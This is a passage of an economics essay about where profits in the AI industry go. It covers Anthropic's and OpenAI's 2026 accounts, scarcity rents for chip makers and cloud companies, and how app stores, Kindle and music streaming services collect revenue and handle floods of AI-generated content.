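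Yet Anthropic also reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for those six months. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 each, and it borrows $100 on a note that converts into ten shares. If the share price rises to $80, the company owes its lender shares worth $800, and it records the $700 increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash.

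Anthropic's notes worked in this way, so the company's loss grew as investors valued it more highly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, puts the revaluation at $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion total. The revaluation is a cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert, but it has no bearing on whether customers pay more than the service costs.

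Computing for training and inference is Anthropic's largest expense. In the last quarter of 2025 the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was taking in more than two dollars. The first-quarter figures below are the first-half totals, including the computing bill in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), minus the second-quarter figures.

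| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | about −12% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | 15% |

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its computing bill by $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar spent on computing brought in only about $1.25 of extra revenue. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of computing, half the quarter's bill, that it had rented at short notice and that cost much more than its long-term contracts. Price cuts on new models and discounts in contracts took about $600 million off revenue, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without them, revenue would have grown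 by $6 billion.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The third-quarter result included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing in future. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October prospectus, and Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that by November the company put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. About half falls due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. For $213.8 billion of the total, Anthropic either has a right to withdraw or will owe the money only if certain conditions are met. Some of the contracts require Anthropic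 to pay even for computing it doesn't use.

Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. At its third-quarter pace, it would take in $67.8 billion of revenue in a year. If it counted the whole $69.8 billion as a computing expense, it would need about $120 billion of revenue, 77% above its current pace, to keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of computing expense. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, so it could reach that level, but it would still owe the money if growth stopped.

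The accounts offer little evidence of lock-in so far. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from services that Anthropic bills by use and the rest from subscriptions. This split doesn't show whether customers are locked in, because those who pay by use can still find it hard to switch. Rijo also reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year before, but in a market growing this fast, they may be spending several times as much with its rivals too. A better test would be whether they stay when a rival has a better or cheaper model.

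Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The company had expected to sell them for $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, Anthropic, 2026), but the final price was $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

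Investors at that price were counting on large future profits. Before the prospectus came out, the research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need gross margins of 40% to 50% and 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion. That revenue would be five to seven times the company's annual pace in the third quarter of 2026.

### OpenAI's losses

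OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $6.7 billion in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The newspaper attributes the growth to new models, lower prices and AI agents that automate customers' work. OpenAI's figures come from press reports because, according to the same article, the company has put off selling shares to the public until 2027.

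OpenAI's operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) notes that the loss grew more slowly than sales, and the adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%. OpenAI was still spending more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes The Wall Street Journal as saying that the company "remains far off from profitability".

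OpenAI's growth may also have stalled. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of September and roughly the same at the end of November, according to a Fortune article of December 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If annualised revenue stayed at $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, still well above the third quarter's because sales rose during the summer. After that, quarterly revenue would stop growing.

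The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) notes that the $50 billion was $20 billion lower than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier. Axios reported in October 2026 that the higher figure had included partners' sales in full. If the same proportion held throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion.

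### The reinvestment trap

The main objection to the providers' case is that they have to spend their profits on staying ahead, which Garicano and Saa-Requejo illustrate with EMI's CT scanner. Narayanan and Kapur describe an "upgrade treadmill" in which each company has to put its revenue, and often more, into the next run while large training runs keep producing better models.

OpenAI's accounts fit this description, but Anthropic's fit it less well. Anthropic's adjusted operating income was positive in the second and third quarters of 2026, after training costs for those months. Sacra, a research company, reports that Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. So it has funded its growth mostly from sales rather than investors' money.

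A model provider can also have a good business despite heavy losses, for example if each model costs three times as much to train as the last and earns twice its own training cost in the following year.

| Year | Earned from last year's model | Spent on training the next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
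| 4 | $18 billion | $27 billion | −$9 billion |

Every model earns twice what it cost, yet the company reports a loss every year, and its losses grow. If it had stopped training after the third model, it would have made $18 billion in the fourth year and $13 billion overall. If it trains the fourth model for $27 billion and that model earns nothing, it will have lost $14 billion overall. Profit on past models is therefore a poor guide to the company's prospects, because the newest model can cost more than all the earlier ones together.

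Rising costs may even help the companies that can afford them, since others will drop out. By Tullock's formula, three equal rivals together keep a third of the prize after subtracting what they spend competing for it, while ten keep a tenth. Whether only three remain depends partly on how cheaply others can imitate the leaders.

The outcome is less clear if training stops producing much better models. The companies would then save most of what they spend on training, but their rivals would catch up, and Narayanan and Kapur expect prices to fall towards the cost of inference. A provider that sold only tokens would have to lower its prices too, while one that had used its lead to embed its software in customers' businesses could keep them up. Staying ahead and locking customers in are therefore more useful together, because the lead attracts customers and the software may keep them after the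 lead is gone.

### Why high gross margins are not yet a rent

A provider's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. That may be too low, since all of Anthropic's computing cost 48% of revenue that quarter, and that included training as well as serving customers. But other direct costs, such as payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude, could lower the margin.

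A provider can have a high gross margin and still earn no economic rent. Suppose it takes in $5 billion in revenue from a model and spends $2 billion running it, for a gross margin of 60%. If it also has to spend $3 billion on the next model to keep its customers, nothing is left.

Anthropic's adjusted operating income is a better guide, because it comes after training costs. But it leaves out the cost of the shares that Anthropic gives its staff, who could earn a great deal elsewhere. Counting that cost and excluding only the $2 billion of donation charges reduces the third-quarter profit from $2.5 billion to about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. That is a respectable profit for a company growing this fast. It is too early to tell whether profits will exceed an ordinary return on the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic has agreed to spend.

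Today's margins may also depend on a shortage of computing power. A provider without spare computers cannot take on a rival's customers, so it has little reason to undercut that rival's prices. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to keep gross margins high, but Narayanan and Kapur think it will pass as companies build more data centres and learn to use them more efficiently. Providers would then have large amounts of computing capacity that they must pay for whether or not they use it, so each would gain by selling its spare capacity at almost any price above the running cost. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies expanded their network capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared.

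## The view that chip makers and cloud companies keep the profits

Some people expect chip makers and cloud companies to keep the profits because every chatbot request runs on advanced processors that only a few factories can make. Fifty thousand people may write houseplant guides with chatbots, and several companies may compete to sell them the chatbots, but they all depend on these processors. On this view, while processors are scarce, much of the profit will go to the companies that supply them.

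### Scarcity rent

Economists call the supplier's extra income scarcity rent, because it exists only while supply cannot catch up with demand. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 AI chips a month at a cost of $10,000 each, including a normal return on the money spent building the factory. If buyers would take all 1,000 chips at $12,000 each, the factory earns a rent of $2 million a month.

Then better AI models make chips more useful, and the buyer with the 1,000th-highest offer is willing to pay $40,000 for one. The factory makes the same 1,000 chips at the same cost, but its rent rises to $30 million a month. The 1,000th buyer gains nothing from the better models, because it now pays exactly what the chip is worth to it. Only buyers who value a chip at more than $40,000 gain.

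The rent shrinks as supply grows. If a second factory opens and the 2,000th keenest buyer would pay only $11,000, the price falls to $11,000, and the two factories share a rent of $2 million. How long a scarcity rent lasts therefore depends largely on how long it takes to build a new factory.

### Why suppliers ration chips

The second of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's three theses is that model providers' suppliers are few and powerful, and will probably stay that way. They cite SemiAnalysis, which in March 2026 identified TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines as the main limit on the growth of AI. AI processors took 9% of those lines' output in 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected the share to reach 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. After that, little capacity would be left to take from phones and other products, so further growth would need new factories or a newer process.

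Nvidia and the big cloud companies hold multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers that a newcomer could not quickly match. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the rents to go to TSMC, the three memory makers and Nvidia, which organises the supply chain although it owns no chip factories. Nvidia is the easiest of these to replace. A cloud company can avoid paying Nvidia by designing its own processor, but it will usually still need TSMC to make the chip and one of the three memory makers to supply the memory.

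Garicano and Saa-Requejo find it puzzling that TSMC and Nvidia ration their products instead of raising prices until demand equals supply. They argue that both companies want as many people as possible to use AI now so that the market will be larger later. A supplier may also hold back because very high prices would encourage customers to finance a rival.

Rationing changes who gets the rent. If the factory in the example charges $25,000 per chip, many more than 1,000 buyers will want one, so it has to choose among them. Each chosen buyer gets a chip that would sell for $40,000 on the open market, which economists call the shadow price. The factory keeps $15 million of the monthly rent, and the chosen buyers share the other $15 million.

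The market for rented computing has a similar gap. CoreWeave, which buys AI processors and rents them out, told investors in November 2026 that it was selling some capacity for more than $40 million a year per megawatt. New four- and five-year contracts were moving towards $20 million to $25 million. Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, calculates that CoreWeave earns about $9 million per megawatt on average. Older and slower chips may explain some of the difference, but customers who signed before prices rose are probably keeping much of the scarcity rent. Many customers for rented computing are model providers.

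### Where $100 of a model provider's revenue goes

Analysts at the bank Barclays estimated in August 2026 how much of the model providers' revenue reaches the cloud companies. According to 高's *AI利润格局*, they compared two hypothetical providers. Lab A earns about 70% of its revenue from customers who pay by the token to use its models in their own software, and the rest from subscriptions. Lab B earns 80% from subscriptions.

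| Out of $100 of the provider's revenue | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies receive | $35 | $41 |
| Cloud companies keep as operating profit | $11.80 | $19.10 |
| Their operating margin | 34% | 47% |

The cloud companies earn more from Lab B because one of them, a partner of the lab, also takes a share of its revenue, up to a limit. Barclays expects that share to end after 2028. Without it, the cloud companies make the same profit per token from both labs.

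The table covers inference only. Providers also spend about $48 of every $100 on training. Barclays estimates that the cloud companies' total AI revenue will equal 90% of the providers' revenue in 2026. If the cloud companies also earn 34% on training, they keep another $16, for a total profit of about $28 on Lab A. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was $15 per $100 of revenue.

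That 90% is down from 153% in 2024, and Barclays expects it to fall to 73% in 2028 as training takes up less of the providers' revenue. The cloud companies' revenue would still grow from about $123 billion to about $500 billion if the providers' revenue grows from $137 billion to $690 billion, as Barclays forecasts.

The estimates give less support to the idea that suppliers take all the profit. Barclays estimates that providers' margin on paid inference rose from the teens in 2025 to between 50% and 65%, or more, in 2026, which would mean they kept a larger part of each sale even during a severe shortage of computing. Some of the increase may come from old contracts for computing at low prices, in which case margins will shrink as providers renew them. Barclays expects margins to fall as competition increases and more computing becomes available.

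### The margins of Nvidia, TSMC and Micron

The cloud companies pass much of their revenue on to hardware makers. About $23 of the $35 they receive from Lab A covers their costs. If half of that goes to Nvidia, Nvidia would keep nearly $8 as operating income, based on its 67% operating margin in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, when it reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion.

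The table below compares Nvidia's gross margin with those of TSMC (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*) and Micron (财联社, 2026, *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡*). Micron's figures leave out some accounting charges.

| Company | Quarter ended | Gross margin | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 25 October 2026 | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| TSMC | 30 September 2026 | 66.4% | 59.5% |
| Micron | 3 September 2026 | 87.0% | 45.7% |

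Micron's results look much like the factory's in the example. Its quarterly revenue rose from $11.3 billion to $54.2 billion in a year, while the cost of making what it sold rose by only about $1 billion. If each unit of memory cost as much to make as before, prices must have roughly quadrupled. The shortage also affected buyers who have nothing to do with AI. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* describes a quarter in which Micron's consumer business shipped less memory but had higher revenue because it had raised prices.

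TSMC has the lowest margin of the three, although Garicano and Saa-Requejo consider its production lines the tightest bottleneck. This is consistent with their view that TSMC is holding prices down. The memory makers, by contrast, have raised prices about as far as the shortage allows.

Memory makers may now be taking some of Nvidia's profits. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). On expected revenue of $130 billion, that would reduce its gross profit by about $4 billion. More expensive memory is one likely reason, but Nvidia is also introducing its new Vera Rubin hardware, and early production often costs more. Similarly, TSMC's margin fell by 1.3 points between the second and third quarters because it shipped more chips made with its new 2-nanometre process, according to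 Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

SK hynix, whose operating margin has reached 80%, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. It says advanced memory is becoming harder to make and new factories take a long time to build (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). SK hynix has an interest in predicting a shortage, but its customers seem to agree. Fourteen large customers have signed supply agreements, usually for five years. These cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). At Micron, customers' advance commitments for later years, which the company books as a liability until it delivers, rose from $0.6 billion to $12.9 billion in a single quarter.

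Still, memory chip profits can disappear quickly. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter of 2023, which ended ten months after ChatGPT's release, it lost 1.8 trillion won, according to Reuters' *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*.

### Railways, airlines and fibre

The history of other industries is a more general reason to doubt that chip makers and cloud companies will keep the profits. Narayanan and Kapur looked at six industries that had to build expensive infrastructure before they could sell anything. In four of them (railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines), the companies that built the infrastructure made thin profits or went bankrupt, and most of the value went to the businesses that used it.

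Railways are the most useful comparison because they were very profitable at first. American railway capital earned an estimated 15% a year up to 1860, counting indirect as well as direct returns, while demand for transport exceeded what the lines could carry. Then the network caught up with demand. Competition cut the companies' margins and many failed, but farmers and manufacturers could still use the track. Profits during the shortage were a poor guide to what investors would earn later.

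Telecoms companies went through the same thing faster when they overbuilt their fibre networks in the 1990s. They knew carrying data was becoming a poor business and tried hard to sell services on top of it, but failed. Companies that used the cheap capacity, such as the large internet firms, made the money instead. Airlines have never really had a profitable period to lose. Narayanan and Kapur put their typical net margin at 2% to 4%, and their investors could often have earned more elsewhere, although cheap flights have helped businesses of every kind.

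One of their colleagues, Mihir Kshirsagar, thinks instead that railway, electricity and telecoms companies kept so little mainly because governments regulated them. If he is right, their history is a weaker guide to AI, since no regulator sets the price of a processor or an hour of computing. Narayanan and Kapur answer that competition between sellers of the same product would have the same effect without a regulator. That is convincing for rented computing, where one supplier's hour of processor time is much like another's, but less so for TSMC, which has hardly any competition in the most advanced chips.

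### Making chips and owning data centres

The two industries that escaped in Narayanan and Kapur's study were chip manufacturing, where TSMC came close to a monopoly, and cloud computing. Both supply the AI industry, so someone who expects chip makers to keep the profits can accept the study's history and still reject its conclusion. They can argue that railway and fibre companies lost money because they owned capacity that anyone with enough capital could duplicate. By contrast, a company whose equipment few others can make gets paid when it delivers, and if its customers have bought too much, those customers have to cut prices to fill their data centres.

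CoreWeave's accounts support the distinction. For every $100 of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it recorded $52 of expense for the declining value of its chips and other assets, and made $6 of operating profit. It also owed $23 in interest per $100 of revenue, and its net loss for the quarter was $709 million, even though there was a shortage and rents were rising. Its results should improve as it replaces old contracts with higher-priced ones, and a company growing this quickly pays for new sites before they earn much. Even so, Nvidia made $67 of operating profit per $100 of revenue in about the same period by selling the chips that companies like CoreWeave rent out.

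The largest cloud companies fall between the two. Others can duplicate their data centres, but customers also use their databases and other software, pay fees to move data out, and sign contracts that commit them to spending a set amount. Narayanan and Kapur think these ties let cloud computing escape the fate of the railways. The ties probably protect cloud companies less well against model providers, which buy computing in huge quantities and can arrange their own. Barclays expects the three largest cloud companies to start losing the providers' business in 2028, when new data centre projects built with financial guarantees open. Long contracts delay this loss, and those that oblige Anthropic to pay for computing it doesn't use shift some of the risk to Anthropic.

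A glut would hurt chip makers too, because their sales depend on customers continuing to build. In the example, once buyers have all the chips they can use, the 1,000th keenest buyer may not want another at any price above cost. Chips wear out or become outdated within years, while buried fibre can last for decades, so replacement orders would return sooner than they did for cable makers. But those orders would come later if old chips stayed useful for longer than expected, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo noted that rents were rising even for Nvidia's older Hopper processors.

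Nvidia has also taken on some of the risk that, according to the reply, falls on its customers. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The new total equals about ten months of revenue at its current pace. The orders help it secure scarce capacity at TSMC and the memory makers, and so keep newcomers out. If demand dropped, Nvidia would still have to buy chips and memory that it could sell only at a discount.

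Investors were harder to impress in autumn 2026. When Micron beat analysts' forecasts at the end of September, its shares barely moved in after-hours trading, according to 财联社, whereas they had risen by more than 13% at one point after its previous results. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by about 13% after the company announced its best quarter ever. Share prices depend on profits for many years ahead, so investors may accept that the rents are enormous but doubt that they will last.

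Nvidia's fall may have had other causes. American regulators were investigating its accounting, and the results were its first since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive, as Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) notes. Micron's shares had already risen 273% since the start of the year, so investors may have expected good results.

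## The view that platforms keep the profits

Some people expect platforms such as Amazon's Kindle store, app stores and music streaming services to keep the profits, because buyers have only so much time and attention. New factories can end the shortage that chip makers profit from, but they can't relieve this one. When almost anyone can make a guide, a song or an app, the hard part is getting somebody to notice it, and platforms largely decide what people notice.

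Suppose 100,000 shoppers a month visit an online bookstore for a houseplant guide and each looks at ten, for a total of a million views. The average guide gets 2,000 views if the store stocks 500 guides, 20 if it stocks 50,000, and one if it stocks a million. As guides multiply, a place among the ten that a shopper sees becomes a scarce input, and the store that owns those places collects the rent.

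The store can collect that rent by taking a commission on each sale or by selling places in the list. A subscription service can instead pay creators from a royalty pool.

### Commissions

Apple has taken 30% of most App Store sales since it opened the store in 2008. It takes 15% from subscriptions after their first year and from developers in its small business program, which covers earnings of up to $1 million a year. In the European Union its standard rate has been 26% since 1 October 2026, under terms that Apple (2026) announced to settle a dispute with the European Commission. Google's service fee starts at 10% of a developer's first $1 million a year, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026), and Google charges separately for handling the payment.

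*App Store and Google Play Fees in 2026* (2026), by PricePush, a company that sells pricing software, calculates how much a developer keeps from a $9.99 monthly subscription. The last two rows show amounts before payment processing costs.

| How the customer pays | Developer keeps, Apple | Developer keeps, Google |
|---|---|---|
| Through the store, first year | $6.99 | $8.49 |
| Through the store, small developer | $8.49 | $8.49 |
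| Through the store in the EU, first year | $7.39 | $8.49 |
| Through the developer's own payment system in the app | $7.99 (EU only) | $8.99 |
| On the developer's website, from a link in a US app | $9.99 | $8.99 |

Apple also charges $99 a year for a developer account, and Google charges $25 once. If 50,000 people each opened an Apple account to sell a plant-care app, Apple would collect nearly $5 million a year even if nobody bought the apps.

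When sellers can enter freely, a store's commission reduces the number who do. Suppose buyers spend $1 million a month on guides and each seller's monthly costs are $20. Without a commission, entry stops at 50,000 sellers. If the store takes 30%, sellers share $700,000 and entry stops at 35,000. The average seller breaks even in both cases. The $300,000 the store collects would otherwise have covered the costs of another 15,000 sellers.

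Falling prices are a bigger threat to a store that earns a percentage of sales. If, as before, competition cut the price of a guide from $4 to $1 while monthly sales rose from 250,000 copies to 400,000, the store's monthly income at a flat 30% would fall from $300,000 to $120,000.

Amazon's Kindle terms protect its income better. Amazon pays authors 70% of the price of most e-books that cost between $2.99 and $9.99, less a small delivery charge, and 35% of the price of most others. On the same figures, ignoring delivery, Amazon's income would fall only from $300,000 to $260,000, while the authors' royalties would drop from $700,000 to $140,000. The terms also discourage price cuts. An author who goes from $2.99 to $1.99 earns about 70 cents a copy instead of $2.09, and needs to sell three times as many copies to earn the same amount.

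Sellers with customers of their own can avoid some of this. Indie Tooling's *Big mobile publishers now earn up to 58% off-store. Should you?* (2026) reports that several mobile game publishers took between 40% and 58% of their revenue through their own web stores in the third quarter of 2026. Their players return often enough to learn that they can pay there. A developer with a first app, which customers find only by searching the app store, has no existing customers to send to a web store.

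The platforms are also trying to charge for sales made elsewhere. Apple takes 5% of digital sales in European apps that customers get outside the App Store. In the United States it currently takes nothing when an app sends customers to a website, but Moon (2026) reports in *Apple proposes taking a 5-to-15 percent cut from external App Store payments* that Apple wants to change this as part of its long court fight with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Regulators and judges have so far done more to reduce app store commissions than rival stores have.

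### Bidding for a place in the list

A Kindle book priced at $4.29 earns its author about $3 a copy after commission. If one in ten people who click on an advertisement for a houseplant guide buys it, a click is worth 30 cents to the author. The store auctions ten advertising places, charging each winner just enough to beat the next bidder.

If clicks cost 10 cents, an author spends $1 on advertising for each sale and keeps $2. An author who missed out on the top ten will offer 11 cents, and someone else will offer 12. The bidding stops only near 30 cents, when advertising costs nearly $3 a sale. Amazon then receives $1.29 in commission and nearly $3 in advertising fees per sale, almost the whole price of the book.

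For the sellers, this ends much as Tullock's contest does, but the store receives the winning bids. If sellers competed by writing a four-hundredth guide to houseplants instead, the time they spent would be lost. Auctions let a platform collect a rent that sellers would otherwise have wasted competing for it.

An author whose guide is better than the rest keeps some of the profit. If one in five people who click buy the guide, a click is worth 60 cents to that author but still costs about 30, so advertising takes $1.50 of each $3. Newcomers who overrate their guides may bid more than a sale is worth, and the store keeps the excess until they give up and others replace them.

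### Royalty pools

Music streaming services and some book subscriptions pay out shares of a pool of money instead of a price per copy. According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, the company puts roughly two-thirds of what it earns from music into royalty pools, one for each of more than 180 markets. Every month it divides each pool by share of listening, so a track with 1% of a market's streams gets 1% of that market's money for recordings. Amazon sets a monthly fund for Kindle Unlimited and divides it by pages read.

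Suppose a service takes $1.5 million a month from subscribers and puts $1 million in the pool. Listeners play 300 million tracks, so each play earns a third of a cent. Then someone uploads a million new tracks, which get 3% of the plays. The new tracks earn $30,000, or three cents each, and the combined income of all the other tracks falls from $1 million to $970,000. The service still pays out $1 million and keeps $500,000, so it loses nothing directly. This fall in earnings per work is called dilution. It happens when the number of works grows faster than the money spent on them.

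A pool also rewards fake listening. A play on Spotify counts after thirty seconds, so one account that plays thirty-second tracks day and night can produce 86,400 plays in a month. At a third of a cent each, those plays are worth $288, far more than a subscription costs. Almost all of that money comes out of other creators' shares. The law firm Venable (2026) calls streaming especially vulnerable for this reason. One track with 86,400 plays from a single listener would be easy to catch, but a cheat can generate thousands of tracks with AI and spread the plays among them.

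### AI music on Deezer and Spotify

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI-generated music. When it started counting in January 2025, AI-generated tracks made up about 10% of daily uploads, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). By June 2026 Deezer was receiving about 90,000 of these tracks a day, more than half of all uploads at the peak. Wendel (2026), writing for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the number was still nearly 90,000 in October.

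These tracks get between 1% and 3% of listening on Deezer, but Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes up to 85% of their streams in 2025 to fraud, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If the same rate still holds, real people playing AI tracks account for only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all listening on Deezer. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from its royalty pool, so by its own account human musicians lose very little.

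Deezer attributes AI tracks' small share of listening to its own decisions. Its software detects these tracks, and the service excludes them from recommendations and editorial playlists. It did this to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. This strongly supports the view that platforms control what people notice, though it is hard to know how many people would have played these tracks anyway, since most uploaders seem to have wanted royalties rather than listeners.

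Spotify offers a partial comparison. An AI-generated band called the Velvet Sundown won a large audience there in 2025, according to Fortune's *spotify asks creators to label songs when theyre ai generated* (2026), so listeners will play such music when they come across it. Deezer found that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, though one track may be a small part of a library that holds hundreds.

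Spotify has used its control over payment as well as over recommendations. Since April 2024, a track has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months, from an undisclosed minimum number of listeners, to earn recording royalties. Spotify says that tracks below this threshold had earned an average of three cents a month. Together they received 0.5% of royalties, or tens of millions of dollars a year, which now goes to the other tracks. *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023), from the copyright research centre CREATe, notes that the size of the royalty pool did not change.

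The threshold makes spreading plays thinly much less profitable. If the account in the example divides its 86,400 monthly plays among 2,000 tracks, each gets about 520 plays a year and earns nothing. If it plays only 1,000 tracks, each just passes 1,000 plays, but a single listener is unlikely to meet the secret minimum number of listeners. Spotify now presents the rule as a defence against AI spam. Schlinger (2026) reports in *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen* that the company found tracks that were probably AI-generated ten times as likely to miss the threshold. Human musicians with small followings also lose their three cents, and the rule has been controversial since its introduction.

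In October 2026 Spotify said that it had cut more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations that year and removed more than 75 million from the service. The second figure may repeat an old count, because Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* shows that Spotify had already reported 75 million removals in September 2025, for the previous twelve months.

The services differ most over money, according to Houghton's comparison of their policies in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026). Spotify still pays ordinary royalties when real people listen to AI music. Tidal, a smaller rival, pays nothing for tracks that are wholly AI-generated. Apple Music and Amazon Music rely mainly on checks by the distributors who deliver the music. Deezer announced in July that it would delete AI tracks that had been used for fraud or that nobody had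 played for six months. The same AI-generated song can therefore earn royalties on one service and nothing on another.

Book and video platforms have set limits too. In September 2023 Amazon restricted self-publishing authors to three new Kindle titles a day, which stops bulk uploads but still lets one account publish more than a thousand books a year. YouTube shares advertising income with approved channels, and in July 2025 it tightened the wording of its rule that mass-produced or repetitive videos cannot earn a share. Since 2020 its terms have also let it run advertisements on videos without paying their makers, so it can stop paying for a video and still earn income from it.

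### Search engines that answer the question

Websites pay no commission to search engines. For most of the web's history, sites informally let search engines copy their pages in exchange for visitors. Search engines that write their own answers change this exchange, because users may no longer need to visit the sites.

*Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) explains how platforms answer questions using text from the web. Software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with similar lists for web passages, and picks the closest matches. A language model then writes the answer, with an instruction to rely on those passages. Someone who asks how often to water an orchid may never open the page the answer came from.

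Friedmann cites several estimates of how much search traffic websites have lost. One is that the worldwide rate at which searchers click through to websites fell 15% in a year. A consultancy estimates that sites have lost between 18% and more than 30% of their visits from search. Ten leading technology publications lost 58% of their Google traffic after 2024, with individual losses of 30% to 90%. If a houseplant site gets 100,000 visits a month from search and earns $10 in advertising for every thousand, losing 30% of those visits costs it $300 of the $1,000 a month they brought in, while the search engine can sell advertisements next to its answer.

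Generated answers probably don't explain all of these losses. Google changes its rankings often, and one site owner whom Friedmann cites claimed to have lost 90% of search traffic in a single day after a March 2024 update, before most people saw generated answers. Some readers have also moved from search engines to chatbots. The ten technology publications are a poor sample of the web, since their readers were probably among the first to use AI.

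Website owners can sell licences, ask search engines not to use their pages, or go to court, as Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, did against the AI search company Perplexity. Friedmann considers claims for copyright infringement, unfair competition and unjust enrichment. A licence is worth more when the search engine can't easily do without the site, as with a newspaper that has exclusive reporting. The houseplant site's permission is worth almost nothing, because hundreds of other sites offer the same advice about orchids.

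Search companies have their own reason for restraint, because their answers will get worse if advertising no longer pays for people to write web pages. But each company bears only part of that harm, and it would lose users at once if it alone went back to showing links. The websites are like Gordon's fishing ground, and the search companies are like the boats.

### What a flood costs the platform

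The main objection to this view is that cheap production hurts platforms too. A store full of bad guides is unpleasant to shop in, and its value to sellers depends on shoppers coming back. Platforms also have to host the new works, sort them and catch cheats.

Sorting AI music from human music looks affordable. Deezer says its software misses two in every thousand AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in every 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, it would miss about 180, and if the number of human tracks is similar, it would wrongly flag fewer than nine. Deezer also earns money by licensing the software to others. Spotify expects AI music to get harder to recognise, which would raise the cost.

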